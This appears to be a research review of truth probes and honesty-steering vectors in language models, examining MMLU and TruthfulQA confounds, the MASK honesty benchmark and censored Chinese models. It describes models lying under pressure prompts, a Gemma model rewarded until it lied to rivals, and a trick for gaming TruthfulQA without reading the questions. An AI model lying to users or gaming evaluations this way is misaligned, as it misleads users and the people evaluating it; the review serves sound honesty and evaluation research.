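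Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, appears to widen the gap. Truth probes reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version.

A single probe trained on all the types of statement and lie together did well on all of them. A general direction therefore exists in the activations, but training on only one type doesn't reliably find it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction also changes with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. When judging a statement required counting more than two items in a list, transfer could fall to chance.

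### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict whether a probe will transfer. The usual cosine between two probes' weights treats every dimension of the activations equally, but most of the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

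similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √[(w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) look nearly opposite by ordinary cosine similarity, which is −0.8. But if the data have variance 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes' weights differ only along the dimension where the data barely vary.

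Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity between probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A high figure is partly expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well.

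This weakens low cosine similarity as evidence that two directions represent different things. Armstrong and colleagues found that correctness directions from different tests were nearly perpendicular by ordinary cosine, but such directions could still rank answers in much the same way. The weighted measure isn't necessarily better for steering, though, because steering adds the whole vector, including parts along which activations rarely vary, and those parts can still affect later layers.

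### Do specific truth directions improve factual answers?

To compare general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their data to find a general direction, removed the shared directions, and then looked for what remained in each dataset. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along the results on 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. For each question they compared the right answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, borrowed from a different question. They measured the change in

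log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The specific directions therefore increased the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 5%, for example from 2 to 2.1, and the general direction reduced them by about 7%.

The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. For the most confident tenth of questions, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. Where the model preferred the wrong answer, steering changed very little and so rarely flipped an answer, a pattern that resembles sharpening. The effective directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

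A direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general direction did. Of the directions tested, it is the one most directly concerned with a model saying something other than its normal answer. The directions that helped came mostly from datasets of facts. If this pattern holds more widely, a direction that improves factual tests is more likely to represent something specific to factual statements than a general form of honesty. The evidence is weak, however, because the effects are tiny and come from one small model. Without a random direction for comparison, it is also hard to know how large a shift steering along any direction would cause.

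ITI's direction for LLaMA-7B also came from factual questions, so a specific factual component could have contributed to its MMLU gain. But Ying and colleagues' directions seldom changed the top answer, and a direction would have to do that to raise an MMLU score.

### What does a deliberate correctness intervention look like?

A method that aims openly at correctness gives a useful comparison. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a probe to predict how far a model's probability for each answer option was from the ideal. If the model gives an option probability p, the target is

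r = 1 − p for the right option, and r = −p for a wrong one.

If the probe predicted r perfectly, adding r to p would give the right option a probability of 1 and every other option 0. In practice, the probe produces an estimate, r̂, from the model's activations. CORAL centres the estimates so that they sum to zero, multiplies them by a strength γ, and adds them to the probabilities. It then sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

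Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.15, +0.15, 0 and 0. With γ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05, so the second option becomes the answer. Unlike ITI, CORAL leaves the activations unchanged and can raise the probability of a different option on each question.

Miao and colleagues trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions and tested it on 2,800 others. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% for Mistral-7B, from 73.2% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 50.8% to 54.0% for DeepSeek-7B. Calibration improved much more, with expected calibration error falling from 18.5% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 22.1% to 6.2% for DeepSeek. The Brier score fell by about a fifth for all three models.

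A second probe, trained on CommonsenseQA and RACE, gave better evidence about generality. It raised accuracy for all three models on all four tests it wasn't trained on, by 0.8 to 15.6 points, with an average of 7.6. The probe must have picked up information about correctness that was missing from the output probabilities. Miao and colleagues didn't test it on cases where correctness and the model's own judgement conflict, so it may still have relied on something like self-judgement.

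An intervention on correctness should therefore raise accuracy and reduce calibration error, including on tests that were not used to build it. Pure sharpening would do neither in an overconfident model, and there is no reason to expect steering that only increased assent to improve calibration. These improvements alone can't rule out honesty, because a model that began reporting better-informed beliefs could show them too. A fixed vector might also produce smaller improvements than CORAL does.

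Comparing ITI's MMLU gain with this profile would require calibration figures for the same run. Miao and colleagues report that ITI lowers MMLU accuracy by 1.9 to 2.8 points on their own models. But for all three models, accuracy with ITI is 96.2% of unsteered accuracy on MMLU, 91.6% on HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning) and 61.4% on a maths test. Separate runs on different models would be very unlikely to give such constant ratios, so these figures are poor evidence about ITI.

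### The right answer and the prescribed answer

The correct answer can also be the one the task asks for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the task asks for, so a probe trained only on ally trials could have learned either one.

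With a rival, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so any score with an AUC of a for the true answers has an AUC of 1 − a for the prescribed answers. An AUC near zero for truth is therefore an AUC near one for the prescribed answers, and doesn't mean that the information about truth has disappeared.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the secret value, the probe may have simply detected a copy of it. The result shows that the value remained available, but not that the model believed it.

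Passing a test on ally trials doesn't show which answer a probe follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every ally trial correctly for one version of the prompt, but on the rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Most truth directions come from data equivalent to ally trials, in which the true answer is also the expected one. Ordinary exams have the same structure, so a direction towards the expected answer could raise MMLU scores and also make a model lie more reliably when its instructions call for lying. Ying and colleagues tried a related case by telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements followed the instruction and true ones broke it. They labelled the true statements as lies. With those labels, a probe that followed literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that followed the instruction near 1. Truth probes scored about 0.55,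 which fits neither.

Jayabahu also found that the better truth probe was less effective for steering. In a version of Gemma instructed to deceive rivals, steering along the direction from both ally and rival trials moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the secret value was 1. The direction from ally trials alone moved it between 16% and 93%. But each push was the same on every trial, so steering along the ally-only direction may only have made the model more or less likely to answer "1".

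## Could the gain come from the format of the test?

ITI's gain on MMLU may have come from the test's resemblance to TruthfulQA, as Li and colleagues suspected. ITI may have made LLaMA-7B better at taking multiple-choice tests, for example by changing how it used the answer letters or which style of answer it preferred. That would raise its score without making it more honest or knowledgeable.

### How much can exam technique add?

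A test that requires the letter of an answer can understate what a model has learned. *OLMES* (2024) tracks OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, during its training. Until about 400 billion tokens, OLMo did no better than guessing on MMLU when it had to give the letter of its answer. It already did better than guessing when its answer was chosen by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer texts.

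Some fully trained models had the same problem. In Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Falcon-7B scored 25.4% on MMLU when the scorer compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 35.0% when it compared those of each option's letter and text together. LLaMA-65B did much better with letters alone (63.6% against 48.8%). LLaMA-7B scored about the same either way (35.1% and 34.2%), so it seems to have been at least partly able to use the letter format.

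In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) trained base models from before November 2023 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from tests other than MMLU, and MMLU scores rose by 8.6 points on average. The training questions could have taught some facts too, but another of their experiments suggests that format mattered more. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage over older ones with the same training compute when the scorer compared answer texts. When the same questions had lettered options, the advantage was 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag, and it nearly vanished after all the models had practised on multiple-choice questions.

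LLaMA-7B dates from the same period as the older models, so practice could plausibly have added more than the 4.5 points gained with ITI. It is less clear whether a fixed vector can supply the same skill, because practice adjusted all of a model's weights. The vector may also have had less to add. MMLU prompts usually include five worked examples, and Li and colleagues' unsteered score of 35.7% is close to the 35.1% that Hugging Face measured with such examples. If their prompts included them too, LLaMA-7B already had examples of the format before steering.

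### How could a truth direction pick up exam technique?

The risk is easiest to see in methods that take their direction from lettered options. Suppose a researcher subtracts the activation at the wrong letter from the activation at the right one, and A is right in 70% of the two-option examples. The average for right answers then contains 0.7 of the direction for A and 0.3 of the direction for B, while the average for wrong answers contains the reverse. The difference includes

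0.4(d_A − d_B)

so steering along it pushes the model towards A on every question. With A right half the time, this term would be zero.

ITI's examples had no answer letters, and the layout shared by its true and false examples should largely cancel in the difference of means. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the format explanation, that ITI's direction just represents "answering a question".

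A fixed vector can still change letter preferences by accident. Suppose D is the right answer, and the model's scores based on content alone are 1.5 for D and 1.2 for A. If the model also adds 0.5 to whichever option comes first, A wins by 1.7 to 1.5. A vector that lowered A's score by 0.5 on every question would let D win without any change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. Models do have directions like this. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), which studies models that write multiple-choice questions, uses a difference of means to shift a model from favouring one answer position to favouring another.

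Correcting a model's preference for one answer letter can raise accuracy. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. Asking each question with the options in three orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on a development set from 85.4% to 90.2%, though only two answers changed.

The gain could also come from answer style. If true answers in TruthfulQA are longer, more hedged or more often negative than false ones, the direction will reflect those features as well as truth. Their effect on MMLU would depend on how the answers were scored. Li and colleagues used EleutherAI's evaluation software, which in January 2023 compared the full text of the options and later switched to comparing their letters. Under the older method, steering toward a style could have directly raised the probability of options written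 in that style. Under the newer one, the model would have to link an option's style to its letter.

### Can a model pass TruthfulQA without seeing the questions?

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives one true answer and several false ones, many of which paraphrase each other. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, so neither can be the one right answer. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, examined 256 questions and found that choosing the odd one out gave 73% accuracy, compared with 22% for guessing. Combining the two tricks could in theory reach about 80%. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied them without seeing the questions and scored 67%, higher than GPT-4 scored at release with the questions.

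The odd-one-out trick can't explain ITI's gain on TruthfulQA, because Li and colleagues scored each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. The trick is still a serious problem for any experiment that lists the options in the prompt.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs each true answer with a single false one, chosen to be similar in form and length where possible. They also argued that models had not been exploiting the old flaw much, since scores on the two versions correlated closely and nearly all models did better on the new one. The correlation is decent evidence for this, but the higher scores are not, because having only two options raises the score for guessing to 50%. Neither result covers a vector trained on TruthfulQA's own answers, which could learn patterns that an ordinary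 model might ignore.

In the new version, a model can still often pick the true answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between the two answers alone, and it was right 83% of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a classifier that used only six surface features, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the word count. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A difference of means taken from these pairs would therefore include 0.19 times whatever direction represents an opening negation. Steering researchers have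 still adopted the new version, for example in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026).

Some of the negation in TruthfulQA's true answers is legitimate, because "no" is often the right reply to a question that assumes a popular myth. To find out whether classifiers had learned the style or the truth, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's activations for TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It got 63.4% right on pairs with natural wording, so it had learned something useful about truth, but an answer's style could still lead it to the wrong choice.

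Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the leak, keeping 476 of 790. Their six-feature classifier dropped to 52.2% on the cleaned set. Activation classifiers trained on the cleaned set did significantly better on the reversed pairs for five of nine models, though the Llama classifier still scored only 45.0%. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related weakness in probes trained on true and false statements, which often classified statements that were neither with high confidence.

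A preference for negative or hedged answers probably wouldn't help much on MMLU, where few options deny a myth. MMLU has cues of its own, and Chandak and colleagues' model scored 39% on it from the answer choices alone, more than LLaMA-7B scored with the questions. But that model was trained specifically to find the cues. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, the same model scored 41% with such training and 23% without it. There is no obvious reason why a direction from TruthfulQA should contain the cues that work on MMLU.

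Style is a more plausible explanation for ITI's gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, for which GPT-4 wrote the false answers. Model-written false answers can be easy to spot. In HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) treats gains on the multiple-choice forms of Natural Questions and TriviaQA as evidence that its TruthfulQA vectors capture general features of truth. Such gains can't support that conclusion until someone has checked whether the false answers differ in style from the true ones.

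### The Gemini experiments

A Google DeepMind project shows how convincing a truthfulness vector can look before these problems are found. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) steered Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with BiDPO, a method that trains the vector itself, whereas ITI averages activations. BiDPO adds the vector at one layer and adjusts it to make the right multiple-choice answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. It also trains the vector to have the reverse effect when subtracted. This training rewards anything that helps the model pick the right option, whether or not it has to do with truth.

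The experiment used 256 TruthfulQA questions for training and 256 others to check the results. Partway through the project, Google updated both models, and most of the good results disappeared. The first column of results is for Flash.

| Test on TruthfulQA | Original Gemini 1.5 | Updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, multiple choice | +16 points | +17.6 points, to 92.6% |
| The 256 training questions as examples in the prompt | +4 points, to 78.8% | 95% |
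| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | +17.8 points | at least 95% |
| Steering, free-form answers | steered model won 56.6% of comparisons | slightly worse than unsteered |
| Vector trained for one step on one question | +10.5 points | no significant gain |

The one-question vector must have triggered something that Gemini could already do, because a single question can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of others. This may have been scepticism towards popular beliefs, or a habit such as picking the odd one out. It probably wasn't a general skill at multiple-choice tests, because the same vector lowered scores by 1.0 point on MMLU and 0.7 on Natural Questions, both in multiple-choice form, though it raised HellaSwag by 0.6. Gemini had presumably already mastered the format, unlike LLaMA-7B.

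Other vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by about 11 points while preserving scores on a range of capability tests. But when the original models wrote out their reasoning before answering, steering improved TruthfulQA scores only slightly and lowered MMLU scores.

Turner and Kurzeja later discovered that one apparent gain in general truthfulness came from reversed labels. On one part of HaluEval, the vector had seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56%. If the model always gave one of the two possible verdicts, its true accuracy had fallen from 75% to 44%. The unsteered score was well below chance, which was a warning that the labels were wrong.

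After the update, steering still raised TruthfulQA scores as much as before. But examples in the prompt helped the updated models far more than the old ones, so steering no longer beat prompting with examples. Adding the vector to a LoRA-trained model no longer helped either. Putting TruthfulQA questions in the prompt also raised the updated Pro model's accuracy on MMLU and Natural Questions, which shows that TruthfulQA examples can improve an MMLU score without steering.

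The free-form results are the strongest evidence about what the vector had learned. On the original Flash model, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the steered answers better slightly more than half the time, which was just statistically significant. On the updated models, the steered answers were slightly worse, and blind ratings by hand confirmed this. Since the vector adds 17.6 points when the options are visible but gives no consistent gain when they aren't, it has probably learned how to choose between TruthfulQA's options. Turner and Kurzeja also came to suspect that it had learned simple patterns in the benchmark.

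### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Reordering the options can show whether the gain comes from letter preferences, and it takes only a few extra runs. Each question appears four times with steering and four times without, so that every option has each letter once in each condition. If an option's score is c + b, where c depends on its content and b on its letter, then averaging over the four orders gives every option the same b, so letter preferences cancel and content decides the answer. A gain that disappears after averaging came mainly from a change in letter preferences, while one that remains must come from the content of the options, which includes their style.

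If the direction came from lettered examples, the next step is to rebuild it from examples in which each letter is the correct answer equally often. A smaller gain would show that the original direction contained a letter preference, but an unchanged gain would not rule one out. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced the letters for 40 datasets, including TruthfulQA, and often found that steering still worked much better when the desired option had one letter than when it had the other.

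*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reverses the answer letters at test time and measures steering effects relative to random vectors of the same length. The average effect was 4.94 with the original letters and about zero with the letters reversed. If the vectors encoded only meaning, the effect would have stayed the same, and if they encoded only letters, it would have changed sign, so an average of zero suggests a mixture. The effect was 5.49 for direct answers, so the vectors did carry some meaning.

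Free-form scoring takes more work, because someone has to judge the answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend giving the model only the question and having a second model compare its reply with the reference answer. On hard maths problems, grades produced this way agreed almost perfectly with the true grades, even when the second model was small (0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice grades reached only 0.26, mostly because models got credit for questions they couldn't answer without the options. If ITI still produced its gain on free-form versions of MMLU questions, format could not be the main cause. If the gain disappeared, format could be the cause, but steering could also be helping the model recognise answers it can't recall. Many MMLU questions would need rewriting for this test, since they make no sense without their options.

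Comparing the vector with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, tests whether the vector adds anything that the same examples would not. Li and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA but not on MMLU. With 5% of the questions, few-shot prompting raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice score from 25.7% to 32.5%, while ITI raised it to 25.9%. Using both also gave 32.5%. For MMLU, the prompt should contain ordinary exam questions unrelated to misconceptions. If these removed ITI's gain, the vector had probably been supplying exam technique. If TruthfulQA examples removed the gain but ordinary ones did not, the cause would more likely be specific to TruthfulQA, perhaps truthfulness or answer style.

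The most demanding check is to train a new direction on the same format with meaningless labels. For a trained vector like BiDPO's, a researcher can mark a random option as right in each question. The vector can then learn to answer with one of the options, but not which ones are true. Any rise in MMLU scores that it causes must come from the format or from general disturbance. If the original vector raises scores no more than this one does, there is no reason to attribute its gain to truth.

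Random labels would work less well for ITI because the two groups would contain the same mix of true and false answers, so the difference between them would be mostly noise. A more useful control would contrast two styles of true answer, such as those that open with "No" and those that don't, with the steering strength set so that its overall effect on the model's predictions matches ITI's. If steering along this direction also raised MMLU by four or five points, answer style would be enough to explain the gain.

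A researcher can also remove the style difference from the original direction by using equal numbers of true and false answers in each style. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses this kind of design to study whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Its probes reached nearly 100% accuracy from format alone until the training data included both kinds of context in both formats. If a truth direction built this way still raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score as much as ITI did, the balanced styles could not be the cause.

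## How can honesty be tested separately from knowledge?

Even an exam with no letter preferences or style cues would test knowledge rather than honesty, because it gives a model no reason to say anything it doesn't believe. To test honesty, researchers usually ask the same question twice, once neutrally to find out what the model believes and once in a situation that rewards a different answer. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model was dishonest, whichever answer is true. This comparison needs only the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on truth probes, which mostly miss sycophantic lies.

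### How MASK works

MASK applies this design to 1,500 examples, of which Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and held back the rest. Each example has a proposition, its true value, some neutral questions about it, and a pressure prompt written by a person. Some pressure prompts give the model a private fact and a motive to hide it. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or to stand by a false claim it has already made. The procedure is:

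1. Ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent or the model doesn't know, record "no belief".
2. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its reply.
3. Have a judge model convert every reply into a value for the proposition. A noncommittal reply such as "some people say" has no value, and under pressure it counts as an evasion.
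4. Compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

Examples that put the relevant fact in the prompt skip the neutral questions, since the prompt already tells the model what is true.

One of the propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model answers 13% each time it gets the neutral question. A pressure prompt, invented for this example, then tells the model to act as press officer for a politician who says poverty has almost vanished, and a journalist asks for the rate.

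| Reply to the journalist | Honesty result | Accuracy result |
|---|---|---|
| "13%" | Honest | Inaccurate |
| "4%" | Lie | Inaccurate |
| "11.4%" | Lie | Inaccurate |
| "Poverty has many causes" | Evasion | Inaccurate |

The model's belief is false here, so its honest answer is wrong, and the only true answer counts as a lie because it contradicts that belief. A truthfulness test would pass the true answer and fail the honest one. The accuracy result depends on the neutral answer, so pressure can't change it and it is the same in every row.

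MASK's main honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model does not lie. This includes examples where the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, so an ignorant model can look honest. The 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 scored 86.9% because it lied on 13.1% of examples, but it was explicitly honest on only 13.9%. On the other 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Llama-3.3-70B was explicitly honest more often, on 24.7% of examples, but scored 55.1% because it lied on 44.9%.

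Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). Part of that fall came from small models that had no beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. A method that only added knowledge should therefore raise MASK's accuracy score but not its honesty score, which might even fall because the model would have more beliefs to lie about.

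### What does steering do to MASK scores?

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the largest gains, from steering Llama-3.3-70B. The direction came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model had the same information in both cases, so the direction can't reflect a difference in knowledge. But the honest reports were also the correct ones, so the examples don't separate honesty from correctness.

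The study compared three ways of applying the direction. SwFC adds the same vector to every token. StTP moves each token on the dishonest side of a boundary to a fixed target on the honest side. StMP moves those tokens in proportion to their distance from the boundary:

ρ' = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

Here ρ is the token's position along the direction and m is the boundary's position. With α = 1, the token lands at its mirror image across the boundary. The study used α = 4, so each token ended up past the boundary, at seven times its original distance from it. A token that started close to the boundary still moved very little.

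The last column of the table shows how honest the model's reports about its own mistakes were judged to be, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the system prompt told it to deflect.

| Method | MASK honesty score | MMLU | Honesty about own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% | 24 |
| StTP | 81.2% | 65.8% | 77 |
| SwFC | 77.1% | about 69% | 75 |
| StMP | 75.5% | 78.9% | 62 |

If a direction carries honesty, we would expect steering along it to raise honesty a lot and change knowledge little. On Llama, StMP comes closest to this, gaining 21.9 points on MASK and losing 3.3 on MMLU. None of the three methods raised Llama's MMLU score, so better exam performance can't explain its honesty gains. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP also raised MASK scores while largely preserving general ability.

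Damage to the model might explain part of these gains. The study describes its MASK score as the fraction of honest answers, but the score probably also counts evasions and missing beliefs as honest. The unsteered model's 53.6% is close to the 55.1% implied by Ren and colleagues' lie rate, and far from their 24.7% for explicit honesty. If steering left the model without a clear statement or a consistent belief on a random 40% of examples, its lie rate would fall from 46.4% to 27.8% and its honesty score would rise to 72.2%, even though no lies had become honest answers.

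The reports about the model's own mistakes are better evidence, because the judge had a list of what the model should disclose and treated omissions as dishonest. Evasion therefore could not have raised those scores to 77. StMP did the least damage but also produced the least candour, with a score of 62, at the low end of the judge's band for partial disclosure.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the steering over many layers. They told models to act as if they were honest or dishonest, and took the main direction of difference between the activations at each layer. The strength at layer ℓ follows a bell curve:

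α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the layer with the strongest push and σ sets the width of the curve. All seven models they tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, scored higher on MASK than without steering, by 6.5 to 17.2 points. Six also scored higher than with the best single-layer push. The exception was Mistral-7B, which reached 40.7% with a single layer and 32.9% with the bell curve.

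The results depended heavily on how the steering was spread across layers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.8% on MASK without steering and 38.0% when the steering strength followed a bell curve across layers. The same total strength gave 24.3% when divided equally over all layers, and only 11.9% when concentrated in a band around the best single layer. But Góral and colleagues used a quarter of MASK to choose their settings and then reported scores for the whole benchmark, which probably inflates the results a little.

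These percentages aren't comparable with those for Llama-3.3-70B. The unsteered scores match Ren and colleagues' figures for explicit honesty, including 18.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. That measure gives no credit for evasion, so a model can raise its score by committing to an answer more often. In their results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lied on 23.5% of examples and neither lied nor told the truth on 57.7%, so steering could have produced the whole 17.2-point gain this way, without preventing any lies. Reporting the rates of honesty, lying, evasion and missing belief separately would settle this.

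Neither steering study reports MASK's accuracy score, which is the most direct check on whether the models' beliefs changed. Góral and colleagues also report no general benchmark scores in their main results, so their gains show that honesty on MASK increased but not that knowledge stayed the same.

### How do prompting and fine-tuning compare?

Telling a model to be honest is much simpler than steering it and sometimes works as well. Ren and colleagues added a system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. They also tested LoRRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the activations an honesty vector would cause, which raised the score by 6.6 points for the smaller model and 13.1 for the larger one.

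Góral and colleagues found steering more effective than LoRRA. Steering scored 38.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, while LoRRA scored 28.2% and 29.8%. They didn't compare either method with an honesty prompt. The study of Llama-3.3-70B notes that in earlier tests at Anthropic, steering reduced lying on MASK by only 15%, compared with about 60% for StTP, and fine-tuning was more effective. The study attributes its own better result to the choice of examples and layer. If so, a weak result from one honesty vector is little evidence of what another could do.

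### Models trained to censor

MASK uses prompts to pressure models into lying. Some Chinese models don't need such prompts, because their developers trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. This makes them a useful positive control. If such a model has learned the facts, steering it along an honesty direction should make it more accurate on censored subjects without changing its accuracy on other subjects. Steering along a correctness direction should improve its accuracy on both.

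In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They collected over 1,500 reference facts from an uncensored model and counted how many each answer mentioned or contradicted. A judge also gave each answer an "honesty score" from 0 to 100. This score measures accuracy and completeness, so it can indicate honesty only when the model knows the facts.

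There is good evidence that Qwen3-32B often knows the correct answers. Without any intervention, it stated 68.8% of the facts more often than it contradicted them over ten attempts at each question. When asked to assess its own answers as if another model had written them, it separated truthful from untruthful ones with a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of answer, so guessing gives 50%.

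The steering vector came from true statements, each paired with an instruction to give accurate information and with one to give false information. Each statement's content and style should therefore largely cancel in the difference of means. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, in per cent except for the honesty score.

| Method | Honesty score | Facts mentioned | Answers with a falsehood |
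|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 61.8 | 24.8 |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 52.3 | 57.2 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuning on honest replies | 52.0 | 55.4 | 32.9 |
| 16 truthful examples in the prompt | 66.1 | 72.3 | 20.7 |
| Continuing plain text, without the chat format | 62.9 | 53.5 | 16.9 |

Steering clearly helped, and more than the honesty prompt or fine-tuning did. None of the methods used data about the censored subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the model. This is the clearest case of a truthfulness vector raising accuracy by releasing knowledge that a model had learned to withhold.

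The vector may still have worked by disrupting censorship instead of increasing honesty. Removing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests and then lightly retraining the model gave almost the same result as steering, with 61.2% of facts mentioned and falsehoods in 23.4% of answers. Adding ordinary chat examples unrelated to truth to the prompt also improved honesty scores. Random noise in the activations helped very little, so general disturbance is not a good explanation.

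On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, steering raised the share of facts mentioned from 14.1% to 23.0% but left falsehoods in about 46% of answers. Fine-tuning on honest replies raised the share of facts to 52.3% and reduced falsehoods to 37.0%. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a vector that contrasted honest admissions of a deceptive purpose with denials. It improved the honesty score about as much as the vector they chose, but didn't reduce falsehoods on their ten development questions. This vector was less useful for stopping false statements even though it was more closely connected to honesty, but ten questions are too few to say much about why.

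The control is only half complete, because Casademunt and colleagues measured steering on censored subjects and not on ordinary ones. The missing comparison is

(change on censored questions) − (change on ordinary questions)

If steering raised scores by 17 points on questions about censored history but only 1 point on equally difficult questions about uncensored history, that would support the explanation that it made the model more honest. Rises of 17 and 15 points would suggest that it improved factual answers in general. The model should often get the uncensored questions wrong before steering, so that its score has room to rise.

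### What happens when the direction is reversed?

Subtracting an honesty direction should make a model less honest. On easy questions with four options, a model that can identify the right answers but avoids them will score below chance (25%), whereas the score of a model too damaged to use its knowledge will fall towards chance. A score well below 25% therefore requires information about which answer is right.

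Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, lies about a share q of those, and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

k(1 − q) + (1 − k)/4

Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses on the rest. If it lies about everything it knows, it scores 2.5%. If it lies about half of what it knows, it scores 47.5%, which damage to the model could also produce. The score falls below 25%, the level expected from guessing, only when the model lies about more than three quarters of what it knows. On 400 questions, guessing would give between about 83 and 117 correct answers 95% of the time, so fewer than 83 would be hard to attribute to guessing.

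Reversing the direction also helps to rule out confidence, because a change in confidence alone doesn't change the score. On easy questions, reversal can't separate honesty from correctness, but it can on questions where the model sincerely believes a wrong answer. Reversing an honesty direction should move the model away from that answer, so with four options it would pick the right one by chance about a third of the time, whereas reversing a correctness direction should leave it wrong.

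Damage to the model can also push a score below chance. Strong steering towards compassion with SwFC lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU accuracy below 25%, although compassion has no obvious connection to choosing wrong answers. The model may have stopped giving valid letters, or kept choosing one that was rarely correct. A test can guard against both problems by scoring only the probabilities of the four letters and making each letter the correct answer equally often.

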